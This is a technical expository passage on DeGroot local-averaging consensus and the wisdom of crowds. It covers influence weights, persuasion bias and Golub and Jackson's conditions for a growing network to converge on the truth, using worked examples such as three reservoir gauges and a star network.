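# Estimating by local averaging: the wisdom of crowds in DeGroot-style consensus without a central aggregator

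## Estimating a quantity by averaging with neighbours

Distributed averaging lets a group estimate an unknown number without collecting its members' estimates in one place. Each member, or agent, starts with its own estimate. It then exchanges estimates with a few neighbours, replaces its estimate with a weighted average of theirs and its own, and repeats. An agent may be a sensor, a robot, a person or a computer program; the arithmetic is the same. Statisticians and economists usually call the procedure the DeGroot model, after Morris DeGroot, who described it in 1974. Under mild conditions on how the agents are connected, their estimates converge to a single number.

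That number can be useful because the average of many rough guesses is often far more accurate than a typical guess, an effect called "the wisdom of crowds". Normally someone has to collect the guesses and average them. Local averaging can provide some of this benefit, and occasionally all of it, when nobody can collect the guesses.

### What a central aggregator would compute

Suppose n agents each estimate the true value of the same unknown quantity. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions, and has variance σ², the mean squared distance from its long-run average. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so knowing one agent's error doesn't help predict another's. A central aggregator computes the crowd average by adding up the estimates and dividing by n.

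The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, here nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error therefore falls from σ for one agent to σ/√n for the average of n agents. If one agent is typically off by 10 kg, the average of a hundred agents is typically off by 1 kg, and the average of ten thousand by 100 grams. When the estimates are unbiased and equally informative, this plain average is a reasonable standard to beat, and *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical study of learning in networks, uses it as the efficient benchmark.

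The best-known example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card and wrote on it a guess at the dressed weight of a fat ox, meaning the weight of the carcass after butchering. The best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. He reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median guess was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 per cent. He thought the result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than one might have expected.

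Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found slips in both figures. The median guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. After Galton's article appeared, a reader of the journal asked about the ordinary mean. Galton's reply, published three weeks after the article, gave it as 1,197 lb, which matches the ox's weight to the pound. Galton attached no importance to this match. He was interested in voting, and in the same reply Galton (1907) insisted that a ballot must return the median, since a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. The mean matters for local averaging because repeated averaging produces means.

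The mean was exactly right partly by luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of 61.9 lb, so the formula gives a typical error of 61.9/√787, or about 2.2 lb, for the mean of 787 independent and unbiased guesses. The formula cannot explain why the Plymouth crowd had so little bias.

Bias needs separate treatment because averaging does nothing to it. The usual measure of an estimate's quality is its mean squared error, the long-run average of its squared distance from the true value, and it splits exactly into two parts:

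mean squared error = bias² + variance

An estimate's error is the difference between the estimate and its long-run mean, plus the difference between that mean and the true value. When the error is squared, the cross term averages to zero, so the mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias. If n agents share the same bias b and their errors are otherwise independent with variance σ², the crowd average has mean squared error b² + σ²/n. A larger crowd reduces the variance but does not change b².

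Suppose the Plymouth competitors had guessed 30 lb too high on average, with the same scatter. A single card would then have had a root-mean-square error of about 69 lb, and the mean of all 787 cards an error of about 30 lb. Ten times as many cards would have reduced the mean's error by only a fraction of a pound. Independence matters as much as the absence of bias, because errors that agents share do not cancel either. In *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020) name these two assumptions as the basis of the conventional statistical account, and note that people's numerical estimates are often lopsided, with most low and a few very high.

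### The averaging rule

Olshevsky (2010), in *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing*, considers a network of sensors with no "fusion center", a machine to which every sensor can send its reading. The sensors can instead flood the network, each passing on every reading it has heard, labelled with its source, until they all hold the full list. Flooding works even when links come and go, but each of the n sensors has to store n entries, so total storage grows with n². Alternatively, the sensors can elect a leader, arrange themselves in a tree beneath it and send their readings up the branches. Olshevsky sees no reason to choose anything else on a fixed network with reliable links, but the tree becomes very hard to maintain once links fail unpredictably. Averaging with neighbours is useful in that case because each sensor needs to store only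 one number, or a few, and the group needs neither a leader nor a tree.

The rule itself is short. A link from agent j to agent i means that i receives j's estimate. Time runs in rounds, and in each round every agent hears its neighbours' current estimates and updates its own. Write xᵢ(t) for agent i's estimate after t rounds, and wᵢⱼ for the weight that agent i gives to agent j's estimate. The weight is zero if i does not hear j, and wᵢᵢ is the weight that i keeps on its own number. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights sum to one. Then

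xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

The weights form the weight matrix W, which has one row for each listening agent and one column for each agent it may hear. If the column x(t) contains the estimates at round t, each round is the multiplication x(t+1) = Wx(t). In the basic model W stays the same from round to round, so t rounds multiply the starting estimates by W t times.

An average never falls outside the range of the numbers averaged. The highest estimate in the group therefore never rises and the lowest never falls, whatever the weights.

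Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, illustrate the rule with three agents in a line. Agents 1 and 3 each hear only agent 2, who hears both of them. Every agent splits its weight equally between itself and whoever it hears, so the rows of W are (½, ½, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (0, ½, ½). Suppose the agents are gauges measuring the depth of a reservoir. The true depth is 17 metres, and their first readings are 12, 24 and 18 metres.

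In the first round, agent 1 averages 12 and 24 to get 18, agent 2 averages all three readings to get 18, and agent 3 averages 24 and 18 to get 21. In the second round, agent 1 averages 18 and 18 and stays at 18, agent 2 averages 18, 18 and 21 to get 19, and agent 3 averages 18 and 21 to get 19.5.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Mean of the three | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
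| Start | 12 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| After round 1 | 18 | 18 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| After round 2 | 18 | 19 | 19.5 | 18.83 | 1.5 |
| In the limit | 18.86 | 18.86 | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0 |

Two rounds of averaging cut the disagreement from 12 metres to 1.5. They also moved the group's mean away from its initial 18 metres, and it does not return. The gauges settle on 18.86 metres because agent 2, in the middle, influences the result more than the other two do. Its first reading has a weight of three sevenths in the final estimate, while theirs have two sevenths each.

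### What an agent knows

Agent 1 in this example knows its own reading, the weights it uses, and whatever agent 2 sends. It does not know that agent 3 exists. In general, an agent sees only its neighbours. It does not know the layout of the network or the number of agents, n, so it could not divide by n even if it had the total. It also does not know how accurate the others are. In Olshevsky's sensor problem, each node knows only the noise level of its own instrument.

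An agent also cannot tell where a neighbour's number came from. When agent 2 reports 18 metres at the start of the second round, that figure is the mean of 12, 24 and 18, so 4 of the 18 metres come from agent 1's own first reading. Agent 1 averages the figure in as if it were all new information. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) treats this as the defining limitation of the model. The first round is statistically sound, because if the errors are independent and normally distributed, a rational agent would also take a weighted average, with weights proportional to each source's precision (one divided by its variance). From the second round on, the reports overlap, and a rational agent would adjust for the repetition. DeGroot's agents keep the same weights throughout, which is why the title calls their learning naïve. A proper adjustment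 would require each agent to work out who had heard what from whom, which is infeasible in a large network.

### Where the model comes from

The social psychologist John French published a first version of the model in 1956. He wanted to measure social power, the ability of one person to sway a group's final opinion. In his model, each person moves to the plain mean of the opinions they can see, including their own. French stated conditions for unanimity without proving them, and Frank Harary corrected and proved them in a chapter of Cartwright's collection *Studies in Social Power* (1959). DeGroot's 1974 paper, which came out of statistics, aimed instead to pool the views of a panel of experts. Each expert has a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity, and the panel combines these into one shared distribution. The weights may be any non-negative numbers that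 sum to one for each expert. Engineers came to the method through other problems. In Olshevsky's account, which begins with DeGroot and omits French, John Tsitsiklis and co-authors studied the same iteration as a way for parallel processors to agree on a number, George Cybenko used a version of it to balance the load of jobs between processors, and Tamás Vicsek and colleagues simulated particles that keep turning towards the average heading of those nearby. Olshevsky says that a later proof that a simplified form of Vicsek's model converges set off an explosion of interest in averaging algorithms.

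Moving from probability distributions to single numbers is a small change. A distribution over five outcomes is a list of five probabilities, and averaging two distributions averages each entry separately, so every entry follows the same rule as the depth of the reservoir. Asking whether the outcome is correct was a larger change. DeGroot's panel seeks a consensus and has no outside standard to judge it by. Golub and Jackson give each agent a starting estimate equal to the true value plus noise that averages to zero, then compare the group with an observer who could pool all the estimates directly.

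### Agreement, the crowd average and the truth

A group that averages locally may aim to agree on any value, on the crowd average, or on a value near the truth. Writers on the subject do not always say which they mean. Golub and Jackson remark that the literature in physics and computer science has generally been about consensus, not its quality. In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, Mossel and Tamuz (2014) distinguish "agreement", where the agents end with the same answer, from "learning", where they end with the right one.

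Some tasks require only agreement. Drifting clocks that must keep a common time, for example, can settle on almost any time as long as they all settle on the same one. The three reservoir gauges would manage that kind of agreement, but they would not agree on the crowd average, which was 18 metres. Whether a group reaches the crowd average depends on the weights in W. Golub and Jackson describe the two extremes, and in both the group agrees at once. If everyone listens only to one agent, the group settles on that agent's reading, whereas if everyone gives everyone equal weight, it settles on the crowd average.

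How close the consensus is to the truth depends on both the weights and the starting estimates. If the starting estimates are unbiased, any weights that produce a consensus produce one that is right on average. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (2025) contains this result for agents with any degree of self-confidence, and *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) includes it as "mean accuracy". The guarantee is weak, because a group that copies one agent is also right on average but no more precise than that agent alone. The weights do affect the variance. For three independent readings of variance σ², the variance is 0.333σ² for the crowd average, 0.347σ² for the consensus of the three gauges, and σ² for a single agent's reading.

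So over many repetitions, the gauges' consensus is only slightly less accurate than the crowd average. On any one occasion, either can be closer to the true depth. The crowd average was closer when the true depth was 17 metres, but the consensus of 18.86 would have been closer had it been 20. Golub and Jackson point out that the consensus equals the best possible average only under very particular weights, but in a growing network it can approach the true value under much looser conditions, even if it never equals the best average for a group of any given size.

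A group can also agree exactly on the crowd average and still be wrong. If all three gauges read two metres too deep, the consensus and the crowd average are both two metres higher than they would otherwise be. Each row of W sums to one, so every round of averaging preserves a constant error in the starting estimates. The agents cannot detect this error because each observes only how far its neighbours' numbers lie from its own, and those differences shrink to zero whether the group is converging on the true depth or on a figure two metres off.

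## Working out what value the group will agree on

Before the first round of local averaging, anyone who knows the weight matrix W can check whether the agents will agree and, if so, calculate how much each starting estimate will contribute to the consensus value. Those contributions also determine how precise the consensus is and whether a larger group would do better.

### Whether the agents will agree

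Two gauges that start with different readings and each adopt the other's every round never agree. If they start at 12 and 24 metres, they read 24 and 12 after one round, 12 and 24 after two, and so on. Golub and Jackson use such a pair as their simplest example of estimates that fail to settle. The mean reading stays at 18 metres, but neither gauge ever reports it.

A network is strongly connected if every agent's estimate can reach every other agent, directly or through intermediaries. In such a network, the estimates converge from every possible start if and only if the network is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its cycles have no common divisor greater than one. A cycle is a chain of links that returns to the agent it started from. The two gauges are strongly connected, but their only cycle has length two, so their estimates can fail to converge. An agent that keeps some weight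 on its own estimate forms a cycle of length one, so one such agent is enough to make a strongly connected network aperiodic.

Self-weight is the easy way to meet the second condition, but a group can also meet it without any. In an example from Golub and Jackson, three agents all ignore their own estimates. Agent 1 splits its weight equally between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2, so the rows of W are (0, ½, ½), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Agents 1 and 2 form a cycle of length two and all three form a cycle of length three, so the estimates converge. If agent 3 copied agent 1 instead, every cycle would have an even length, and the group could oscillate like the two gauges.

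The conditions lead to agreement because, after enough rounds, every agent's estimate contains some share of every starting estimate. Call the smallest of these shares m. The highest estimate at that point includes at least a share m of the lowest starting estimate, and the lowest includes at least a share m of the highest, so the gap between them is at most 1 − 2m times its original size. Each further set of the same number of rounds shrinks the gap by at least the same factor, so it approaches zero. In the three-agent example, the mixing takes five rounds and m is one eighth, so every five rounds remove at least a quarter of the disagreement, and usually more. Starting estimates of 10, 20 and 30 become 16.25, 20 and 17.5 after five rounds, which reduces the gap from 20 to 3.75.

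Some networks are not strongly connected, for instance because some agents receive messages but never send any. Golub and Jackson handle these networks by looking for closed groups, sets of agents who give no weight to anyone outside the set. A closed group with no smaller closed group inside it is strongly connected, so its members reach a consensus if the group is aperiodic. If the network has only one such group, everyone else converges to that group's consensus, and the outsiders' starting estimates have no influence on it. A sensor with a broken transmitter, for example, contributes nothing to the result. If the network has two such groups, each settles on its own value, and the remaining agents finish somewhere between the two. An agent that gives all its weight to itself is a closed group of one. If every other agent listens to it, directly or indirectly, everyone ends up with its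 starting estimate.

### Each agent's share of the result

Every round takes weighted averages, so the consensus is itself a weighted average of the starting estimates:

consensus = s₁x₁(0) + s₂x₂(0) + … + sₙxₙ(0)

The number sᵢ is agent i's influence weight. The influence weights are never negative, and they sum to one.

One observation is enough to find them. If the agents began from their estimates after round 1 instead of their original ones, they would reach the same consensus, since they would only be joining the same process one round late. Write s for the row of influence weights. The consensus is then sx(0), and also sx(1), which equals sWx(0). These two expressions agree for every possible set of starting estimates only if

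s = sW

For a single agent, this means

sᵢ = s₁w₁ᵢ + s₂w₂ᵢ + … + sₙwₙᵢ

An agent's influence is the sum of the weights that all agents, including itself, place on it, each multiplied by the influence of the agent placing it. So an agent becomes influential when influential agents listen to it. This means that the row of influences, s, is a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue one. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a classical result on non-negative matrices, a strongly connected network has exactly one such row whose entries sum to one (Golub, 2025, *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*).

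In the three-agent example, only agent 2 listens to agent 1, and it gives agent 1 its full weight, so s₁ = s₂. Only agent 1 listens to agent 3, and it gives agent 3 half its weight, so s₃ = ½s₁. Since s₁, s₂ and s₃ must sum to one, s = (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). From starting estimates of 10, 20 and 30, the group agrees on 4 + 8 + 6 = 18, while the crowd average is 20.

The equation also provides a check on a running system. Because s = sW, the sum of the estimates weighted by influence stays the same in every round, even when the plain mean changes. After five rounds the three agents hold 16.25, 20 and 17.5, and the weighted sum is still (2/5)(16.25) + (2/5)(20) + (1/5)(17.5) = 18.

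The weights can also be found without solving equations. Multiplying W by itself many times gives a matrix whose rows are all close to s. An operator who doesn't know W can start one agent at 1 and all the others at 0, then run the system. The consensus value is that agent's influence weight. Mossel and Tamuz describe the weights using a random walk that starts at any agent and repeatedly steps from the current agent to one it listens to, with probability equal to the weight it gives that agent. In the long run, the probability that the walk is at agent i is sᵢ. Google's PageRank uses the same idea to score web pages.

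The answer is especially simple when links run both ways and each agent divides its weight equally among its neighbours. Suppose agent i has dᵢ neighbours, and D is the sum of all the agents' degrees. Then

sᵢ = dᵢ/D

To check this, take any neighbour j of agent i. It has influence dⱼ/D and gives agent i a weight of 1/dⱼ, so it contributes 1/D to agent i's influence. Agent i has dᵢ neighbours, so their contributions add up to dᵢ/D. If agents also include their own estimates in the average, each counts as its own neighbour and every degree rises by one. The three reservoir gauges in a line then have degrees of 2, 3 and 2, so their influence weights are two sevenths, three sevenths and two sevenths.

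An agent can also gain influence by putting more weight on its own estimate. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* gives a formula for the gain. If an agent moves a fraction z of its weight from its usual average to its own current estimate, and nobody else changes anything, its influence relative to everyone else's is multiplied by 1/(1 − z). If the first reservoir gauge does this with z = 1/2, it puts three quarters of its weight on its own reading, and the influence weights change from 2 : 3 : 2 to 4 : 3 : 2. The gauge now has the most influence on the result, though its reading is no more accurate than before.

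### Persuasion bias

Under equal attention, influence depends only on the links, so a faulty instrument in the middle of the network has more influence than a good one at the edge. This happens because agents treat repeated information as new, which DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call persuasion bias in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. The bias favours well-connected agents because their estimates reach the others by many routes.

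Repetition does no harm if every estimate is repeated to the same extent. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, compare two four-agent networks from DeMarzo and colleagues. In one, the agents form a circle, and each listens to itself and the agents on either side. Each agent's influence weight is a quarter, so the group agrees on the crowd average even though no agent corrects for repetition.

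In the other network, some agents have more listeners than others:

| Agent | Listens to | Share in the group's mean after one round | Influence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 35% | 38% |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 15% | 7% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 23% | 19% |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 27% | 36% |

Agents 3 and 4 each have two listeners besides themselves, but agent 4 has almost twice as much influence because one of its listeners is agent 1, whom everyone listens to. Counting listeners is therefore an unreliable way to estimate influence when links run only one way.

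The third column matters if the group has time for only one round. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) extends the idea of influence to any number of rounds. After one round, an agent's share in the group's mean is the average weight that all n agents place on it, which is the sum of its column of W divided by n. Over later rounds, these shares approach the influence weights. Agent 2's share falls from 15 per cent to 7 because the only other agent that listens to it, agent 3, has fairly little influence.

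### How precise the consensus is

Because the influence weights sum to one, the error of the consensus is s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ, where eᵢ is the error in agent i's starting estimate. If the starting estimates are unbiased and independent, and agent i's has variance σᵢ², then

variance of the consensus = s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂² + … + sₙ²σₙ²

Given the accuracy of the individual agents, the group's accuracy depends only on how influence is distributed among them, so W matters only through s. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (Tian, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) takes this point from earlier work and uses it to redesign a group's influence weights. Two networks with different links are equally precise if they give the same agents the same influence.

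When every agent has the same variance σ², the formula reduces to σ² multiplied by the sum of the squared influence weights. The crowd average of m agents has variance σ²/m, so the consensus is as precise as a crowd average of

effective crowd size = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

agents. This number is n when everyone has equal influence, and it falls to one when a single agent has all of it. It is 2.9 for the three reservoir gauges and 3.2 for the uneven four-agent network, so in neither case is much lost. Mossel and Tamuz prove a matching result for yes-or-no questions. If the agents' first answers are independent and equally reliable, a group of a given size has the best chance of being right when influence is equal.

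Larger networks can lose much more precision. In a star of ten agents, one hub exchanges estimates with nine leaves, and the leaves exchange estimates only with the hub. Each agent gives equal weight to its own estimate and every estimate it hears. The hub has degree 10 and each leaf has degree 2, counting the agent itself, for a total of 28. The hub's influence weight is therefore 10/28, or 36 per cent, and each leaf's is 2/28, or 7 per cent. The squared weights sum to 136/784, so the effective crowd size is about 5.8, and the ten agents' consensus is no more precise than a plain average of six estimates.

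Persuasion bias is easy to see in this star. In the first round the hub averages all ten starting estimates, so it holds exactly the crowd average, the best available answer. Each leaf averages its own estimate with the hub's. In the second round the hub averages its figure with those of the nine leaves. Half of each leaf's figure is the hub's own starting estimate, so the share of that estimate in the hub's figure jumps from 10 per cent to 46 per cent, and the hub's effective crowd size drops from 10 to about 4. The hub's effective crowd size eventually recovers to 5.8, the same as every leaf's.

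Adding more leaves hardly reduces the hub's influence. In a star of n agents, the degrees sum to 3n − 2, so the hub's influence is n/(3n − 2), which tends to one third as n grows.

| Agents in the star | Hub's influence | Effective crowd size | Typical error of the consensus | Typical error of the crowd average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.357 | 5.8 | 0.42σ | 0.32σ |
| 100 | 0.336 | 8.5 | 0.34σ | 0.10σ |
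| 1,000 | 0.334 | 8.95 | 0.33σ | 0.03σ |
| No limit | 1/3 | 9 | σ/3 | 0 |

However many leaves join, the star never does better than nine equally weighted agents. A third of the hub's error always remains in the consensus, and the leaves cannot average it out. (The fault lies in the equal weights, and other weights on the same links can remove it.)

### When a growing network finds the truth

Golub and Jackson's main theorem separates networks like the star from those in which more agents do bring the group to the truth. It concerns a sequence of networks of increasing size n. For each network they let the averaging run until the agents agree, and then ask what happens to the consensus as n grows. The sequence is wise if the consensus converges in probability to the true value, meaning that the chance of missing by more than any fixed margin tends to zero. Their theorem is:

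*A sequence of networks is wise if and only if the largest influence weight tends to zero.*

The proof starts from the variance formula. Let s_max be the largest influence weight in a given network, and suppose that no agent's variance exceeds v. Each sᵢ² is at most s_max × sᵢ, and the influence weights sum to one, so

variance of the consensus ≤ v(s₁² + … + sₙ²) ≤ v × s_max

If s_max tends to zero, so does the variance of the consensus. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any random quantity with a finite variance, the chance of missing the mean by more than ε is at most the variance divided by ε². The mean here is the true value, so the chance of missing the true value by more than ε also tends to zero. Suppose each agent is typically off by 10 kg and no influence weight exceeds 0.001. The variance of the consensus is then at most 0.1 kg², and the chance of an error above 1 kg is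 at most 10 per cent.

For the other direction, suppose the largest influence weight does not tend to zero. Then there is some positive number c such that, in arbitrarily large networks, one agent has influence of at least c. Golub and Jackson assume that every agent's variance is at least some positive σ², so in those networks the variance of the consensus is at least c²σ². An estimate that is almost always right could still have a large variance because of rare but enormous errors, but Golub and Jackson exclude this by assuming that all the starting estimates lie within a fixed range. Under that assumption, if the consensus converged to the truth, its variance would shrink to zero. Since its variance does not, the consensus does not converge to the truth.

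The starting estimates must have a minimum variance because otherwise a group could find the truth by giving all its influence to agents who already knew it. This requirement makes wisdom a property of the network alone, so if a sequence of networks is wise for one set of starting estimates that meets the assumptions, it is wise for all of them.

For a single network of fixed size whose agents are all equally accurate, the same inequalities put the effective crowd size between 1/s_max and 1/s_max². An engineer who knows only that the most influential agent has 1 per cent of the influence can conclude that the group is equivalent to between 100 and 10,000 independent agents.

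On a two-way network with equal attention, influence is proportional to degree, so by the theorem the sequence is wise if and only if the largest degree, divided by the sum of all the degrees, tends to zero. This condition is easy to satisfy. A connected network of n agents has at least n − 1 links, and each link adds two to the sum of the degrees. In a network of 10,000 agents, one with 100 neighbours therefore has at most about half a per cent of the influence. Even with an agent linked to everyone, the sequence is wise if the average number of links the others have among themselves grows without limit as the network grows. The star does not meet the condition because its hub accounts for about a third of the sum of the degrees at every size.

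### Prominent groups

Influence can also build up in a small group instead of one agent. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if, after some number of rounds, every agent outside it gives it some weight, directly or through others. The group's prominence, p, is the smallest weight any outsider gives it after those rounds. If p stays above some fixed positive number as the network grows, while the group's size stays bounded, the sequence of networks is not wise.

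The reason is a simple bound. Let S be the group's combined influence. The agents outside have combined influence 1 − S, and each gives the group a weight of at least p over the chosen number of rounds. The equation s = sW still holds when several rounds count as one, so S is at least p(1 − S). Rearranging gives

S ≥ p/(1 + p)

In the star, every leaf gives the hub half its weight in a single round, so p is one half and the hub's influence must be at least one third, which equals the limit in the table.

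Suppose a million agents each give a combined 10 per cent or more of their weight to the same five commentators. The five together then have at least one eleventh of the influence, so the effective crowd size cannot exceed 605, even if they share that influence equally. This limit holds however widely the agents spread the rest of their weight.

Golub and Jackson state in a short version of their paper that the converse also holds. After enough rounds, the weight each agent gives to agent i is close to sᵢ, so an agent whose influence never falls below a fixed level is a prominent group by itself. But the number of rounds this takes may grow with the network, so looking for prominent groups can be as hard as calculating the influence weights. In an essay, Golub considers the test useful mainly for showing quickly that a network is not wise, and writes that nobody yet knows conditions for wisdom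 that are both exact and easy to interpret.

### Balance and dispersion

Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together guarantee wisdom. Both involve only the weights in W, so one can check them without following the averaging over many rounds.

The first condition, balance, limits the ratio between the weight a small group receives from the rest of the network and the weight it gives back. This ratio must stay below some fixed number as the network grows, though that number need not be close to one. The limit must hold for every group up to a certain size, and that size must also grow without bound, however slowly.

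The star violates balance. Each leaf gives the hub half its weight, so the hub receives a total of (n − 1)/2 but gives the leaves less than one. Golub and Jackson let the weights in a star vary and find that the hub's influence is a/(a + b), where a is the weight each leaf gives the hub and b is the total weight the hub gives the leaves. The hub's influence therefore depends on the ratio of a to b, not on how large they are. If each leaf gives the hub only 1 per cent of its weight, and the hub gives the leaves only 1 per cent of its own in total, the hub still has half the influence. An agent can thus dominate the outcome even when everyone gives it very little weight, as long as it gives them equally little in total.

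The second condition, minimal out-dispersion, prevents small groups from listening only to a narrow part of the network. If a group's size is above some minimum and stays bounded as the network grows, the group must give at least a fixed amount of weight to any set that contains nearly all the agents.

Golub and Jackson's example of a failure is a line in which each agent gives three quarters of its weight to the agent in front and one quarter to the agent behind. The first agent has nobody in front and keeps the three quarters for itself, and the last has nobody behind and keeps the quarter. Each agent then has a third of the influence of the one in front. In a long line, the first agent has two thirds of all the influence and the second has two ninths. The effective crowd size is about two, and adding more agents to the line doesn't increase it appreciably.

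The local weights in this line look normal. Most agents receive as much weight from others as they give, and even the first receives only three times as much as it gives, so the line satisfies balance. The first agent also has only one listener apart from itself. Its influence is mostly indirect: each agent behind it gives most of its weight to the agent ahead, so influence accumulates at the front. The line fails the second condition because its agents give no weight to anyone beyond their immediate neighbours.

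The line satisfies balance but not dispersion. A star with fixed weights fails both, since its leaves listen only to the hub and themselves. To get a network that fails only balance, Golub and Jackson treat two rounds of the star as one. Each leaf then hears from all the others through the hub, which satisfies dispersion, but the influence weights stay the same and the hub still dominates.

The argument that both conditions together produce wisdom uses a rule that follows from s = sW. For any group, the total weight that members give to outsiders equals the total weight that outsiders give to members, when the weight each agent gives is multiplied by that agent's influence. If a few agents kept a fixed share of the influence as the network grew, nearly everyone else would have almost none. The influential agents are few and can give only a limited amount of weight, so balance limits the weight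 they receive. Since that weight comes from agents with almost no influence, the total they receive, multiplied by influence, would shrink to almost nothing. The total they give would not, because the second condition requires them to give weight to the rest of the network, so the two totals could not stay equal. Golub and Jackson's full proof is considerably longer, because influence can fall off gradually, with no clear division between the influential agents and the rest.

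The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails either may still be good. If n agents stand in a circle and each weights itself and its two neighbours equally, everyone has influence 1/n, and the sequence of such circles is wise as n grows. But a small group in the circle gives weight only to its own members and the agents next to it, so the circle fails the second condition. When W is known, it is better to calculate the influence weights directly.

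### Exact pooling and nearly exact pooling

DeMarzo and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion about the same model. As Brandts and colleagues restate their theorem, a group of fixed size agrees on the best possible estimate, the one an observer would calculate from all the starting estimates and their precisions, if and only if the network is balanced. This means that for every agent i, the weights that i's listeners, including i itself, give to their own estimates must sum to exactly one. If all the agents are equally accurate and weight everyone they hear equally, every column of W must then sum to one, which makes W doubly stochastic.

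Golub and Jackson's condition is also called balance, but it is far weaker than DeMarzo and colleagues'. It allows a group to receive many times as much weight as it gives, as long as the ratio stays bounded. DeMarzo and colleagues' condition requires the two to be equal, which is why Golub and Jackson describe it as a knife-edge. The circle of four agents satisfies this stricter condition, but if one agent also begins listening to the agent opposite, the columns no longer sum to one and the consensus is no longer the best estimate.

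When agents' errors are independent, the best influence weights are proportional to each agent's precision. Any set of precisions has only one such set of weights, and almost any change to a network moves the group away from it. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* gives the general formula, which also covers correlated errors.

Moving slightly away costs very little, however. For equally accurate agents,

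s₁² + … + sₙ² = 1/n + (s₁ − 1/n)² + … + (sₙ − 1/n)²

The first term on the right is what the crowd average would achieve, and the remaining terms are the loss from unequal influence. Each of these losses is the square of a departure from equality, so small departures produce much smaller losses. If no agent in a network of 1,000 has more than twice its equal share of influence, the effective crowd size is at least 500, and the group's typical error is at most 1.4 times that of the crowd average. This group fails DeMarzo and colleagues' test, but its error still tends to zero if the same limit holds as the network grows. The two theorems are compatible because DeMarzo and colleagues' test is for the best estimate a given group can make, which is a stricter standard than having the error disappear as the group grows.

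A wise sequence may produce accurate estimates only when the group is very large. In one hypothetical sequence, the most influential agent has 32 per cent of the influence when there are 100 agents, 18 per cent when there are 1,000, and 10 per cent when there are 10,000, with the others sharing the rest equally. If the decline continues at that rate, the sequence is wise, but the group of 10,000 has an effective crowd size of only 99. Anyone relying on a particular network should therefore calculate its effective crowd size, since its present accuracy can't be inferred from its membership in a wise sequence.

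### The assumptions behind the theorem

Golub and Jackson's theorem requires the starting estimates to be independent and unbiased. The agents can differ in accuracy, as long as their variances stay above a positive minimum. Because the estimates are independent, the variance formula contains only squared influence weights. If two agents tend to make the same mistakes, the formula gains a term for that pair, and small influence weights no longer guarantee a small variance. Tian and colleagues note that most theoretical work assumes unbiased estimates, although experiments suggest that people's estimates are usually biased.

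The theorem also assumes that the weights never change. Every round multiplies the estimates by the same W, which is why a single row of influence weights exists. If agents alter their weights or links fail, the final shares of influence depend on the whole sequence of matrices. The update rule must also be a weighted average. Golub describes the behaviour of more general, non-linear rules on large networks as a wide-open problem, and existing results rest on technical assumptions that fail for several standard models of social networks.

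Finally, every message must arrive exactly as the sender sent it, because the weighted sum of the estimates stays constant only if each agent averages its neighbours' true current values. An error in a message changes that sum, and later rounds of averaging preserve the change. The agents must also continue until they agree, but the theorem puts no limit on how many rounds this takes, and a wise network can converge very slowly.

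## Choosing weights when each agent sees only its neighbours

With equal attention, the ten-agent star is only as precise as a plain average of six estimates. Other weights on the same links can give each agent exactly a tenth of the influence, so the consensus equals the crowd average. Someone with a map of the network could calculate such weights directly. Whether agents without a map can find them from what they observe depends mainly on whether the links run both ways.

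### Why the columns of W must sum to one

In each round, agent j's old estimate contributes to the new estimate of every agent that listens to it, including j itself. Column j of W contains the weights those agents give it. If every column sums to one, each old estimate has a total weight of one in the sum of the new estimates, so the sum and the mean stay the same from round to round. The only value the agents can agree on is then the average of their initial estimates.

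The condition is also necessary. If a group agrees on the crowd average from every possible start, each agent has an influence weight of 1/n, and the row s = (1/n, …, 1/n) satisfies s = sW only if every column of W sums to one. *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (Chen, Michelusi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full requirement: the rows and columns of W each sum to one, and every eigenvalue except a single eigenvalue of 1 is smaller than one in absolute value. The eigenvalue condition excludes the two gauges that swap readings forever, because their weight matrix is doubly stochastic but has an eigenvalue of −1.

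Choosing weights is difficult because each agent controls only its own row of W. Agent i can make row i sum to one without consulting anyone, but it cannot observe the weights that other agents give it, which are in column i.

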